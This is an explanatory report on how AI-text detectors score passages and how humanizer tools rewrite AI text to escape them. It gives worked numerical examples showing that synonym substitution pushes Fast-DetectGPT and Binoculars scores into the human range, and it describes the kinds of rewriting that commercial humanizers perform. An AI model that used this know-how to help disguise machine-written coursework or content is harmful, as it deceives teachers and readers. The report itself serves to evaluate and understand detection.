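# How humanizer tools affect the accuracy of commercial and open AI-text detectors

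## What are AI-text detectors and humanizers, and how are detection errors counted?

An AI-text detector is a program that gives a passage a higher score the more it resembles the output of a language model. A humanizer is a tool that rewrites AI-generated text so that detectors classify it as human. Detectors came first. OpenAI built one in 2019 for the output of its GPT-2 model. Humanizers multiplied after 2023, when researchers found that a paraphrasing model could reword AI text, keep its meaning and largely escape detection, according to *DAMAGE* (2025) by Masrour, Emi and Spero. All three work for Pangram Labs, which sells a detector.

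Universities use detectors to check coursework, often through Turnitin, the plagiarism-checking service. Publishing houses run manuscripts through Pangram, according to The Week's *Pangram* (2026), and at least one journalist checks his own drafts with it before publication. People who hire writers use detectors too. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) describes a prospective client who told ghostwriter Sally McGraw that several detectors had flagged a sample McGraw had written herself. The client hired someone else, but cited experience and fit as the reasons. AI developers use detectors to filter machine-written text out of the training data for new models, and according to *DACTYL* (2025) they may accept more false alarms than people checking for plagiarism would.

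Humanizer companies sell mainly to students, but also to marketers who publish AI-written blog posts in bulk and don't want search engines to notice. Oman Observer's *Student cheating impossible to detect in an AI era* (2026) describes promotional videos all over TikTok and YouTube, only some of them labelled as advertisements. Monthly leaderboards compare 11 to 14 humanizers on the same source texts, using scores from five to seven commercial detectors, according to *Humanized but Still True?* (2026). One vendor claims more than 22 million users and refunds the cost of any rewrite that a detector still flags. The same vendor also advertises its own detector with "99%+" accuracy, according to *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026).

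### Four kinds of text

A detector may meet four kinds of text, and they differ in who wrote the draft and who chose the final wording.

| Kind of text | Who wrote the draft | Who worded the final version | Possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided human | A person | The same person | The detector flags it |
| Fully AI-generated | An AI model | The same model | The detector misses it |
| Humanized | An AI model | A humanizer | The detector misses it |
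| AI-polished | A person | An AI model, in part or throughout | The detector flags it, which is an error only on some definitions |

Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, built a benchmark on much the same idea, separating the origin of the content from the origin of the wording. They took 1,800 human texts (news, stories and web pages) and had four openly available models write new texts on the same topics, rewrite the human originals, and then rewrite their own output. The last condition produces paraphrased text, which is not quite the same as humanized text. The instructions asked only for a faithful rewording, and Perrone and Romano deliberately left out any request to "humanize" the text or avoid detection. Results on this condition therefore don't carry over directly to commercial humanizers.

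AI-polished text is hard to classify. Perrone and Romano count a flag on a rewritten human text as a correct detection, because a model chose the words. A student whose teacher allows help with grammar would call the same flag a false accusation. Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, show that much of this disagreement comes from a threshold that researchers often leave unstated, the minimum share of AI-written words that makes a document "AI". A document in which a model wrote 30% of the words is AI text if the minimum is 20% but human text if it is 50%. Dycke and colleagues also label words that a person wrote and a model corrected as "mixed", and don't count them towards the share.

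Some vendors no longer limit results to "human" or "AI". Pangram advertises four classes (fully human, lightly AI-assisted, moderately AI-assisted and fully AI-generated), and GPTZero has a middle class for mixed or lightly edited text. For detectors that give only a yes or a no, Jabarian and Imas (2025) suggest in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* that schools require a very low rate of false flags, so that light assistance mostly goes unflagged, though more AI essays also go undetected.

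### Open or commercial, likelihood-based or trained

An open detector has public code and model weights, while a commercial detector is a paid service whose weights the company keeps private. Detectors also differ in method. A likelihood-based detector scores how predictable a text is to a language model and needs no labelled examples, whereas a trained classifier learns from texts labelled as human or AI.

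Whether a detector is open or commercial is independent of whether it is likelihood-based or a trained classifier, though the two divisions are easy to confuse. Open detectors can be of either type. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, the two that researchers test most often, are likelihood-based, while RADAR and several detectors built on the language model RoBERTa are trained classifiers. Among commercial vendors, Pangram's staff describe a trained classifier in *DAMAGE*, but most others disclose far less. The usual groupings mix the two divisions. *RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of more than six million generated texts, sorts twelve detectors into "neural", "metric-based" and "commercial", of which the first two are methods and the third is a business model.

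The mix-up can distort a conclusion. Jabarian and Imas report that commercial detectors outperform open-source ones, but the only open detector they tested was a RoBERTa classifier trained on GPT-2 output, and they ran it on text from 2025 models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. It did about as well as guessing. That is good evidence against using an old trained classifier on text from new models, but it doesn't show how well Binoculars works. When Dugan and colleagues set every detector to flag 5% of human texts, Binoculars caught 79.6% of the AI texts, more than the commercial detector GPTZero (66.5%) but less than another, Originality.ai (85.0%). The smaller of two RoBERTa classifiers trained on GPT-2 output caught 59.1%. These figures date from 2024 and the products have changed since, but open detectors already varied widely in accuracy.

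### Counting errors on an invented example

Suppose two detectors, A and B, score the same 110 texts. People wrote 100 of them without help, and an AI model generated the other 10. All the scores below are invented.

| | 100 human texts | 10 AI texts |
|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 95 score 0.20; 4 score 0.90; 1 scores 0.93 | 8 score 0.70; 2 score 0.95 |
| Detector B | 60 score 0.10; 35 score 0.30; 4 score 0.40; 1 scores 0.85 | 3 score 0.20; 7 score 0.90 |

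A detector labels a text as AI when its score is above a set threshold. At a threshold of 0.50, Detector A flags all ten AI texts, so its detection rate (the share of AI texts it flags, also called the true positive rate) is 100% and its miss rate (the share it doesn't flag) is zero. It also flags five of the 100 human texts, so its false-positive rate is 5%. Detector B flags seven AI texts and one human text, so its detection rate is 70%, its miss rate is 30% and its false-positive rate is 1%.

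The false-positive rate is the share of human texts that a detector flags, and the miss rate is the share of AI texts that it doesn't flag. The false-positive rate therefore doesn't by itself give the chance that a flagged text is human-written. Raising the threshold for flagging a text lowers the false-positive rate and raises the miss rate, though either rate may stay the same.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, combines the two kinds of error. At 0.50, detector B gets 106 of 110 verdicts right, or 96%. A detector that never flags anything would get 100 of 110 right, or 91%, because most of the texts are human. The "99.9%+ accuracy" on Pangram's home page is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the mix of human and AI texts tested. The company's other claim, which The Week reports as one misidentification in 24,000 cases, probably refers to a false-positive rate,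 which would be about 0.004% and more useful to a buyer.

### Why comparisons need the same false-positive rate

At a threshold of 0.50, detector A catches 100% of AI texts and the other detector catches 70%, but A also wrongly flags five times as many human texts. Comparing them fairly requires a separate threshold for each, set so that both wrongly flag the same share of human texts.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
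|---|---|---|
| Detection rate at 5% false positives | 100% (threshold 0.50) | 70% (threshold 0.35) |
| Detection rate at 1% false positives | 20% (threshold 0.92) | 70% (threshold 0.50) |
| AUROC | 0.96 | 0.88 |

Detector A clearly catches more AI texts than B at a 5% false positive rate, but at 1% B catches more than three times as many as A. Someone screening product reviews might therefore prefer A, while a university disciplinary office might prefer B. Neither could have chosen sensibly from the results at 0.50.

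Real detectors differ much more than these two because their scores share no common scale. *Who Writes What* (2025) gives the false-positive rates of several open detectors on RAID's human texts at the same raw threshold of 0.5. Binoculars flagged 0.00% of the texts, RADAR 3.48%, Fast-DetectGPT 23.2%, and GLTR, an older likelihood-based tool, 99.3%. At a threshold of 0.95, GLTR's rate falls to 0.05%.

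Researchers therefore choose a target false-positive rate and set the detector's threshold to match it. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, set each detector's threshold at the 99th percentile of its scores on half of their human documents, so that 1% scored above it, and measured everything on the other half. Averaged over nine detectors, the thresholds flagged 1.1% of the held-out human texts in one collection and 0.9% in another. Some detectors can't reach a low target. Dugan and colleagues could not get the false-positive rate of ZeroGPT, a commercial service, below 16.9%.

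Others choose the threshold that maximises Youden's J, the detection rate minus the false-positive rate. Jabarian and Imas report results this way and also under fixed caps on false positives. Youden's J gives a one-point gain in detection the same weight as a one-point rise in false positives. For detector A, this method would select a threshold of 0.50, where J is 100 − 5 = 95 points, compared with 20 − 1 = 19 at the stricter setting. At 0.50, the detector wrongly flags one human writer in twenty.

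In the invented set, the 1% rate comes from a single text, which is far too few for a real evaluation. *IdeaLens* (2026) calibrates its detector on 80,000 human documents and uses only thresholds with at least 25 expected false positives. Even a well-measured rate may not hold for other kinds of writing. A threshold that flags 1% of news articles may flag a higher or lower share of student essays, so the *IdeaLens* evaluations measure the false-positive rate again on each new set of human texts.

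### Why a high AUROC can go with poor detection

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes a detector's performance in one number that doesn't depend on a chosen threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen AI text scores higher than a randomly chosen human text. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

The invented set has 10 × 100 = 1,000 pairs of one AI text and one human text. For detector A, the two AI texts at 0.95 outscore all 100 human texts (200 pairs), and the eight at 0.70 outscore 95 each (760 pairs). That is 960 of 1,000 pairs, an AUROC of 0.96. For detector B, the sum is 7 × 100 + 3 × 60 = 880 pairs, an AUROC of 0.88. Detector A therefore has the higher AUROC, even though it is the one that catches only 20% of AI texts at a 1% false positive rate.

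AUROC is also the detection rate averaged over every false-positive rate from 0 to 100%, so a detector can score higher because of its results at false-positive rates too high to use. Suppose detector A catches 20% of AI texts at false-positive rates below 5% and all of them above that. Its AUROC is 0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 1.00 = 0.96. Detector B catches 70% at false-positive rates below 40% and all of them above that, so its AUROC is 0.40 × 0.70 + 0.60 × 1.00 = 0.88. A beats B only between 5% and 40% false positives, a range no school or publisher could use. The range below 1%, where they might want to operate, makes up a hundredth of the average.

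*Beyond Easy Wins* (2025) proposes a weighted AUROC as a remedy, in which the weight halves with every increase of five percentage points in the false-positive rate. On the invented scores, the weighted AUROC is about 0.60 for A and 0.70 for B, which reverses their order.

The same reversal occurs with real detectors. On unaltered texts from RAID, Shill and Nandi measured a higher AUROC for RADAR (0.874) than for Binoculars (0.854), but at 1% false positives RADAR caught 24% of the AI texts and Binoculars caught 74%. In *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models*, Tufts, Zhao and Li (2024) found one case in which a detector with an AUROC of 0.89 caught under 20% of AI texts at 1% false positives. Across all their tests, AUROC tracked the detection rate most closely at false-positive rates of 40% to 60%, and less well below 20%. LogRank, an older likelihood-based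 method, had an overall AUROC of 0.78 and caught 40% of AI texts at 5% false positives but only 9% at 1%.

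## How do likelihood-based detectors and trained classifiers decide?

Likelihood-based detectors score a text with a short formula, and anyone with the right language models can recompute the score. Trained classifiers compute their scores with millions or billions of learned weights, so those scores depend on which texts the developers collected and how they labelled them.

### Why raw predictability is not enough

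A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Glimpse* (2024), a paper on running likelihood-based detectors with proprietary models, gives the example of a text that begins with "President", where the probabilities for the next token include 0.37 for "Joe", 0.24 for "Biden" and 0.11 for "Donald".

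Detectors use the logarithms of these probabilities because logarithms can be added over a passage, whereas multiplying the probabilities would give an extremely small number. The natural logarithm of 0.37 is −0.99 and that of 0.11 is −2.21. Surprisal is the same quantity without the minus sign, so "Donald", at 2.21, is the more surprising continuation. The average surprisal per token is the logarithm of a text's perplexity, so an average of 2.0 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7.4.

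AI text tends to have low perplexity, so a simple detector flags any text whose perplexity is low. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild et al., 2024) shows that this rule can misclassify text, because perplexity also depends on the prompt and the subject. When GPT-4 was asked for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist, its reply had a log-perplexity of 2.20, well above the average for both human and AI text. The detector doesn't have the prompt, and without it the subject is surprising regardless of who wrote the text. Human text can also have low perplexity. After "1, 2, 3", the continuation "4, 5, 6" is almost perfectly predictable, whether a person or a machine writes it. Bob Dylan's "Blowin' in the Wind" has a log-perplexity of 1.11, compared with 3.30 for an unreleased Dylan song, presumably because the famous lyrics occur many times in the model's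 training data.

Raw perplexity depends on both the topic and the author's word choices. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars correct for the topic by estimating how surprising a language model's own choices would have been at the same points in the text, and comparing that with how surprising the actual words are.

### Fast-DetectGPT: subtracting the expected value

The earlier *DetectGPT* (2023) compares a passage with slightly altered copies of itself. A separate language model, T5, produces about a hundred copies, each differing from the original in roughly 15% of its tokens. A scoring model then computes the log-probability of the original and of every copy. AI text tends to be near a local peak in log-probability, so most alterations make it less probable, while alterations to human text can raise or lower its log-probability. The method takes a lot of computation because the scoring model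 has to process each copy from scratch.

Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, replaced the altered copies with a calculation at each position:

1. A language model goes through the passage once. At each position it gives the probabilities of all possible next tokens, given the words that actually come before.
2. The detector draws alternative tokens from those probabilities, by default 10,000 at each position. Every draw uses the original text as context, so an alternative at one position never affects the next.
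3. A scoring model, which may be the same model or a different one, gives the log-probability of the real passage and of the alternatives.
4. The detector subtracts the alternatives' mean from the real passage's log-probability and divides the result by their standard deviation.

As a formula:

score = (log-probability of the text − mean log-probability of the alternatives) ÷ standard deviation of the alternatives

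A program can also compute the mean and standard deviation exactly from the probabilities, without drawing samples.

In the "President" example, suppose for simplicity that the remaining 0.28 of the probability belongs to one further token. The expected log-probability, which is the average of the four logarithms weighted by their probabilities, is −1.31, and the standard deviation is 0.36. The log-probability of "Joe" is 0.32 above the expected value, and that of "Donald" is 0.90 below it. Either choice alone is weak evidence about the author, but a steady preference for tokens with above-expected log-probabilities adds up to stronger evidence over a few hundred tokens.

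Bao and colleagues argue that this preference arises because models lean towards probable tokens, while people choose words for what they want to say. In their tests, AI passages scored around 3 and human passages around 0. A score of 3 means that the passage is three standard deviations more probable than the average alternative. A generator that picked each token at random, in exactly the proportions given by the scoring model, would also average 0, so scores around 3 imply that the generators favoured probable tokens more than those proportions do. This happens, for instance, when their settings rule out unlikely tokens.

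Fast-DetectGPT took about four minutes to process news texts that took DetectGPT about 22 hours. It also separated human from machine text better. When the scoring model was the one that had written the text, Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC averaged 0.989 over five models, against 0.955 for DetectGPT. For ChatGPT and GPT-4, Bao and colleagues had to score the text with a substitute model, and Fast-DetectGPT reached 0.934 against DetectGPT's 0.723. The paper's reported improvement of "around 75%" is the share of the gap between DetectGPT's AUROC and a perfect 1.0 that Fast-DetectGPT closed, not a 75% rise in AUROC. At a 1% false-positive rate, Fast-DetectGPT caught 80% of the ChatGPT texts.

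Bao and colleagues don't fix a universal threshold. They leave the user to choose one that balances the two kinds of error.

### Binoculars: dividing by the expected value

Binoculars uses a ratio:

score = log-perplexity of the text ÷ log cross-perplexity

The numerator is the average surprisal of the actual tokens under Falcon-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion parameters. The denominator also uses Falcon-7B, the same model before instruction tuning, which trains a language model to act as an assistant. At each position, the detector calculates the surprisal of every candidate next token under Falcon-7B-Instruct and averages these values, weighted by the probabilities Falcon-7B gives the candidates. Averaged over the passage, the result is a cross-entropy, which is the surprisal to expect if Falcon-7B had chosen the words.

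A low Binoculars score points to AI, whereas in Fast-DetectGPT a high score does. Human text averages about 1 on Binoculars, so its words are about as surprising to one model as a second model's choices would have been. The capybara text scored 0.73 despite its high raw log-perplexity, so its cross-perplexity must have been about 3.0. The text was surprising, but much less so than its subject would lead one to expect. Random strings of tokens average about 1.35, well on the human side.

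Hans and colleagues found that the method works best with two models that perform similarly. Using Falcon-7B in both roles was competitive but slightly worse. When they then instruction-tuned the second model in stages, detection improved almost steadily.

Binoculars counts a text as AI if it scores below a global threshold of 0.901. Hans and colleagues chose this value because it gave the highest accuracy on a set of news, stories, essays and medical abstracts with equal numbers of human and AI texts. On such a balanced set, the most accurate threshold also has the highest Youden's J. The paper's best-known result, that Binoculars catches over 90% of ChatGPT texts at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, comes from a separate calculation that fixes the false-positive rate in advance, so it does not describe the 0.901 threshold.

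The default Binoculars threshold of 0.901 also doesn't carry over safely to new text. *Humanized but Still True?* reports that this threshold flagged almost no AI text in its development data, so the study reset it using its own human texts. A user who keeps the default may see very few false accusations because the detector hardly flags anything.

Famous texts can produce false positives. The US Constitution has a log-perplexity of 0.668 and a log cross-perplexity of 0.879, which gives a score of 0.76. Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech scores 0.81. Hans and colleagues tested eleven well-known texts, and three were classified as AI-generated. They defend the result by arguing that a language model could well reproduce a memorized text word for word, and they suggest that flagging such text may even be welcome in a plagiarism check, but the result is obviously wrong as evidence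 of who wrote the Constitution.

### One passage through both formulas

In a hypothetical example, someone replaces some of the words in a 100-token AI passage with less common synonyms. Both detectors use Falcon-7B to supply the alternatives and Falcon-7B-Instruct to score them.

| | Before rewriting | After word substitution |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the passage | −200 | −238 |
| Expected log-probability | −240 | −245 |
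| Standard deviation | 12 | 12.5 |
| **Fast-DetectGPT score** | 40 ÷ 12 = **3.33** | 7 ÷ 12.5 = **0.56** |
| Average surprisal per token | 2.00 | 2.38 |
| Cross-entropy per token | 2.40 | 2.45 |
| **Binoculars score** | 2.00 ÷ 2.40 = **0.83** | 2.38 ÷ 2.45 = **0.97** |

Before rewriting, the passage is 40 units more probable than the average alternative, a difference of more than three standard deviations. Fast-DetectGPT gives it a score typical of AI text and Binoculars scores it below 0.901, so both classify it as AI.

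The substitution lowers the log-probability by 38, because the new words are less likely in their places than the old ones were. The expected value falls by only 5. It falls because the new words are a slightly odd context for the words that follow, which makes the model's predictions a little less certain. This also raises the standard deviation. The gap between actual and expected therefore shrinks from 40 to 7, and Fast-DetectGPT's score drops most of the way to the human average of 0. The Binoculars score rises past 0.901, so the passage now counts as human, although a machine wrote the draft and its meaning may be the same as before. Neither formula measures a text's meaning or origin. Bao, Rong and colleagues (2026) found in *Triospect* that real humanizers also shift the Fast-DetectGPT scores of AI texts towards the human range, until the AI and human scores overlap.

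A change of topic affects the scores differently. Suppose the unedited passage had been about an astrophysicist capybara, with a log-probability of −300, an expected value of −340 and the same standard deviation of 12. Its surprisal would be 3.0 per token, higher than the humanized passage's, so a detector that relied on raw perplexity would rate it the more human of the two. Fast-DetectGPT would still give 3.33 and Binoculars 0.88, so both would still flag it.

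When the two detectors share a pair of models, as they do here and in *Humanized but Still True?*, they work from the same two quantities. The sampled alternatives average −240 over 100 tokens, which is the cross-entropy of 2.40 per token with the sign reversed. One score can be computed from the other:

Fast-DetectGPT score = (1 − Binoculars score) × (number of tokens × cross-entropy ÷ standard deviation)

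For the original passage, the last bracket is 240 ÷ 12 = 20, and 20 × (1 − 0.833) = 3.33. The two detectors are therefore not independent. A rewrite that evades one will usually shift the other's score in the same direction, so their agreement adds little evidence.

Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars respond differently to length. If the passage were 400 tokens long with the same averages, the gap would grow from 40 to 160, but the standard deviation would only double to 24 because the chance variations partly cancel out. Fast-DetectGPT's score would rise from 3.33 to 6.67, while the Binoculars score would stay at 0.83. Human writing that is slightly more predictable than expected, by 0.05 per token, would have a Fast-DetectGPT score of 0.42 at 100 tokens and 1.67 at 1,600. A Fast-DetectGPT threshold set on short passages may therefore flag too many long human-written ones.

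Both methods also need a scoring model that resembles the unknown generator. Bao and colleagues justify using substitutes on the grounds that language models learn from similar bodies of human text and so share many characteristics. Adam, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *GPTZero*, tested how far this holds for newer models. They all worked at GPTZero at the time, so they were testing rivals to their own product. They collected texts by GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 Fast, with no humanizing. At a threshold that allowed 1% false positives, Binoculars caught 41.9% of the AI essays and none of the AI-written scientific abstracts. Fast-DetectGPT caught 33.0% of the essays and 4.4% of the abstracts. The test ran Binoculars with a pair of Llama 2 models instead of the Falcon pair, which may have lowered its detection rate, but Falcon-7B is about as old. The formulas haven't changed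 since 2024, but people now use newer models to write essays.

### How Pangram builds a trained classifier

A trained classifier learns from examples of human and AI text, so it doesn't need another model to stand in for the generator. Its developers have to prevent it from telling the examples apart by features unrelated to whether a human or an AI wrote them.

The Pangram detector that Masrour and colleagues describe starts from Mistral NeMo, an open language model with about 12 billion parameters. They replace the layer that normally computes probabilities for the next token with a classification head, a single layer that turns the model's internal state at the last token into a verdict of human or AI. They freeze the original weights and train only the head and a small set of added weights. They limit the model to 512 tokens at a time so that it will rely on short-range features of the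 writing.

In *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, Emi and Spero (2024) consider the training data more important than the architecture. They assembled about 28 million human documents, including product reviews, books, scientific papers and student essays. All of the documents date from 2021 or earlier, so they are unlikely to contain AI text. Emi and Spero kept 4 million of them out of training to measure false positives.

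Emi and Spero need AI texts that differ from their human texts in authorship and as little else as possible. If the human texts were restaurant reviews and the AI texts were essays on climate change, a classifier could score perfectly by recognizing the topic. They therefore generate a "mirror" for each human text, an AI text on the same topic and of the same length. For a review, the prompt contains the star rating, the business name and the word count. For an essay, a model first suggests a title for the human essay and then writes a new essay under that title. Some prompts include the opening sentences of the original, which pushes the AI text towards the same style and makes it harder to classify. Emi and Spero also remove phrases such as "Sure, here is an essay about…", since a classifier would otherwise learn to look for those and little else.

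Adam and colleagues describe the same danger in public datasets. In one collection of scientific papers, the human texts are entirely in lower case with stray spaces around the punctuation, while the AI texts have normal capitals and spacing. A classifier trained on that collection could label its texts almost perfectly but be useless on a student's essay.

Matched data alone didn't produce a good enough detector. Emi and Spero found that accuracy levelled off at around 40,000 examples for each kind of writing and stayed below 98% even with a million examples in total. They think the reason is that most examples are easy. After a few thousand reviews the classifier can tell nearly all the human ones from the AI ones, and more of the same teaches it nothing. So they went looking for hard examples, using a procedure they call hard negative mining with synthetic mirrors:

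1. Train a first classifier on about 40,000 examples per kind of writing.
2. Run it over the large pool of human texts and collect those that it wrongly flags as AI.
3. Take up to 10,000 of these false positives per kind of writing and generate an AI mirror for each.
4. Add the false positives, labelled human, and their mirrors, labelled AI, to the training set, and retrain.
5. Repeat until the new classifier is no better than the last.

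Each training round adds human texts that the current classifier labels as AI-written, along with AI texts on the same subjects, so the classifier learns finer differences between the two. On the 4 million held-out human texts, the false-positive rate fell from 2.29% to 0.02%. It fell from 5.34% to 0.05% for Wikipedia articles and from 0.55% to 0.001% for news.

These are the company's own measurements. The held-out texts also come from the same collections as the training texts, so they show how rarely the classifier flags familiar kinds of writing. Emi and Spero left email out of training to test an unfamiliar kind, but the report gives its false-positive rate as 0.8% in one place and 0.00% in another. If the higher figure is right, the rate for email was about forty times the rate for familiar kinds of writing, though still under 1%.

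The classifier did well on AI models that were not used in its training. Emi and Spero tested it on 1,300 texts from each of seven such open models, and it detected more than 99.6% of each model's texts at a 1% false-positive rate. However, nearly all of these models were instruction-tuned for chat or similar use.

### What GPTZero and Turnitin disclose

GPTZero began as a likelihood-based detector. Emi and Spero describe its original version as a combination of perplexity and "burstiness", the variation of perplexity over the course of a text. GPTZero still lists both on its website among the factors that AI detectors most commonly look for, though it now defines burstiness as variation in sentence length and style. Adam and colleagues describe the current product as a deep-learning classifier trained on labelled examples. They say they chose this approach because it performs better than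 likelihood-based methods on the kinds of text it was trained on. They don't disclose the architecture.

GPTZero gives each document three probabilities, for human, AI and mixed, and also scores each sentence. It divides the AI class further into purely AI-generated text, human text polished by AI, and AI text paraphrased by AI. Adam and colleagues adopted the mixed class to separate the proportion of AI text from the detector's confidence. With a single score, a result of 50% might mean that the detector is certain AI wrote half the document, or that it is 50% confident AI wrote all of it.

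The training database holds about 16 million news documents and 8 million web articles, but only 234,000 essays. Users can dispute a verdict, and the company groups disputed documents to find the kinds of writing that its next training run should cover better. This resembles how Pangram mines its own false positives, except that customers report the errors. After the classifier runs, a further step adjusts the three probabilities to reduce false positives. The published scores include this adjustment, and nobody outside the company can tell how much it contributes.

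Turnitin's detector is a transformer, the neural network design behind current language models, trained on AI text and the company's own collection of academic writing. It gives each sentence a score between 0 and 1, taking the surrounding text into account. Sentences that score above a threshold count as AI, and the document's result is the percentage of sentences that do. Turnitin doesn't publish the threshold.

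A Turnitin result of 40% means that the model classified two fifths of the sentences it evaluated as AI-written, not that there is a 40% chance the student used AI. Turnitin shows no figure below 20% because it considers false positives too likely in that range. In an essay with 50 evaluated sentences, the instructor would see only an asterisk if nine were flagged (18%), but would see the score and the highlighted text if ten were (20%). English submissions need at least 300 words of prose, and the model leaves out lists, headings, tables and references. According to Turnitin's *AI writing FAQs UK* (2023), the company split each paper into overlapping segments of about five to ten sentences. In October 2026, it changed the model's architecture to improve accuracy where a text switches between human and AI writing.

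Turnitin's FAQ gives two slightly contradictory accounts of what its model responds to, though both can be true. One answer explains that language models choose highly probable words, that people don't, and that the classifiers "are trained to detect these differences in word probability". Another says that nobody has programmed the model to measure perplexity or burstiness, and that it learns its own patterns, which the company can't always explain individually. A classifier may pick up on word probability as one useful pattern among many without ever calculating it. The popular explanation of AI detection, that the software measures how predictable the prose is, therefore describes Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars much better than it describes the product most universities use.

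Turnitin added detection of paraphrased AI text in December 2023 and of humanized text in August 2025, according to its release notes, *AI writing detection model*. Pangram and GPTZero also train their detectors on humanized text.

### Open classifiers, and what a classifier learns

The open trained classifiers work like the commercial ones, but with smaller models and older training examples. OpenAI based its GPT-2 detector on RoBERTa, a language model that researchers often adapt for classification. The company later trained another RoBERTa classifier on a wider range of AI text, but withdrew it in 2023 because of its low accuracy.

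*RADAR* (2023) introduced a classifier trained against a second model that paraphrases AI text. The classifier is trained to recognize the paraphrases, and each model improves in response to the other, which should make the classifier less dependent on surface wording. The released version is a large RoBERTa model that processes at most 512 tokens and gives the probability that a text is AI-generated. Emi and Spero object that the method needs a separate detector for each language model whose text it should recognize, which would limit its practical use.

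Each of these classifiers was trained on text from particular models and tends to miss text from others. The GPT-2 detector failed on the newer models that Jabarian and Imas tested. Adam and colleagues concede that GPTZero can generalize poorly to the early models GPT-2 and OPT. Turnitin says its English detector can recognize text from more than thirty models, the newest from March 2026.

Masrour and colleagues deliberately trained only on text from instruction-tuned models. They left out base models, which have had only pretraining, because these write noticeably worse and few people use them. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, found that two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, judged text from base models mostly human. This suggests that these detectors have learned to recognize the effects of instruction tuning and the immediate context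 more than features common to all machine-written text.

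## What does a humanizer change in a text?

Some humanizers replace single words and leave the sentences otherwise unchanged. Others rewrite whole paragraphs, and a few add nonsensical text. In *DAMAGE* (2025), Masrour and colleagues audited 19 tools, which they chose by search popularity and academic relevance. Sixteen were humanizers and three were paraphrasers, including Grammarly and QuillBot. The researchers read several samples from each tool and noted how it changed vocabulary, sentence structure and grammar.

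### The kinds of change in Pangram's audit

The most conservative tools replace individual words and short phrases with synonyms, keeping each sentence's position and meaning, and sometimes its phrasing. Masrour and colleagues associate this approach with rule-based tools. Several seemed to take synonyms from a dictionary and occasionally used one that didn't fit the context.

Synonym replacement directly changes the signal that likelihood-based detectors use. *NormDetect* (2026), a paper on detecting machine-written web text, reports that GLTR's developers showed that AI text favours words near the top of a language model's ranking of likely continuations. A synonym taken from a dictionary, without regard to this ranking, will often rank lower. Sentence order and length hardly change, however, so a classifier that has learned such patterns may still recognize them.

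Other tools reword groups of sentences or entire paragraphs, add sentences and delete redundant ones. Many of these tools are language models with special instructions. Masrour and colleagues extracted the instructions from one popular humanizer, which included responding "in a conversational tone". Another was instructed to write at college level. The output of tools built on language models tends to differ more from the source than that of rule-based ones.

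The effect of such restructuring on predictability is harder to foresee, because a language model has again chosen the words. In *Voice Under Revision*, Van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro improve or rewrite 300 personal stories, with no aim of avoiding detection. All three models' rewrites had lower perplexity under GPT-2 than the originals, by a wide margin for GPT-5.4 and a narrow one for Gemini. Ordinary rewriting by a language model can therefore make a text score as more AI-like on a likelihood-based scale, and a humanizer built on such a model may have some of the same effect.

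Some tools also change the writing level. A few produce formal academic prose whatever the source, and others write at an elementary, middle or high school level. One tool in the audit turned university-level text into middle-school text and added punctuation mistakes. The better tools kept the level and tone of the original. Lowering the level removes formal vocabulary that a trained classifier may associate with AI, but plain, common words are often easier for a language model to predict. The same change could therefore lower a text's score on one detector and raise it on another.

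The worst tools added nonsense. One rewrite credited a remark about community service to "Westwood, 2013", a source that doesn't exist. Another had a row of question marks in brackets where a reference might go. A third followed a sentence about students' effort with "CGSizeMake pp 18-23", a function name from Apple's programming libraries with page numbers attached. Strings like the last two are very hard to predict, so they can make a passage look more human to a likelihood-based detector. An invented citation probably has less effect on detection because its form is conventional, but it adds a false claim to the text.

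### Three tiers of quality

Masrour and colleagues sorted the tools into three tiers by how fluent the rewrites were and how faithful they were to the source, without considering how well each tool evaded detectors. They then had GPT-4o compare passages with their humanized versions and choose the more fluent and coherent of each pair, using 25 samples per tool.

| Tier | Tools | Typical rewrite | GPT-4o preferred the humanized version |
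|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 8 | Keeps the tone, vocabulary level and complexity | 26.0% |
| Middle | 4 | Lowers the quality but keeps the message | 14.7% |
| Lowest | 7 | Adds nonsense and often distorts the meaning | 2.7% |

Even with the best tier of tools, the humanized version lost roughly three in four comparisons with the original, when it would have lost about half if rewriting made no difference to quality. One of these tools sometimes inserted personal pronouns that were not in the source, and another put quotation marks around a title for no reason.

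The percentages follow the same order as the hand-sorted tiers, which suggests that the tiers reflect a real difference. The exact figures are less certain, since GPT-4o may prefer an AI draft partly because it resembles its own writing. The two lower percentages also don't fit the number of tools in their tiers. Four tools with 25 samples each make 100 comparisons, and 14.67% of 100 is not a whole number. The test may have used a slightly different grouping from the one in the paper's appendix.

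### Do the facts survive?

A humanizer can keep the general meaning of a text and still get a detail wrong. Public leaderboards use embedding similarity to measure how well a rewrite keeps the meaning. A model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Changing a year or dropping a name barely alters the list, so the score can miss these errors.

Such measures suggest that humanizing affects wording more than content. In *Triospect*, Bao and colleagues compared AI texts with versions humanized in six ways, including human editing and three commercial tools. They scored each pair for similarity of meaning and for similarity of grammar, which compares sequences of parts of speech. The standard deviation was 23.1% of the mean for the grammar scores and 6.1% for the meaning scores, and Bao and colleagues conclude that content stays largely stable.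 However, these figures measure how much the scores varied between texts. The variation would also be small if every rewrite had lost the same amount of meaning.

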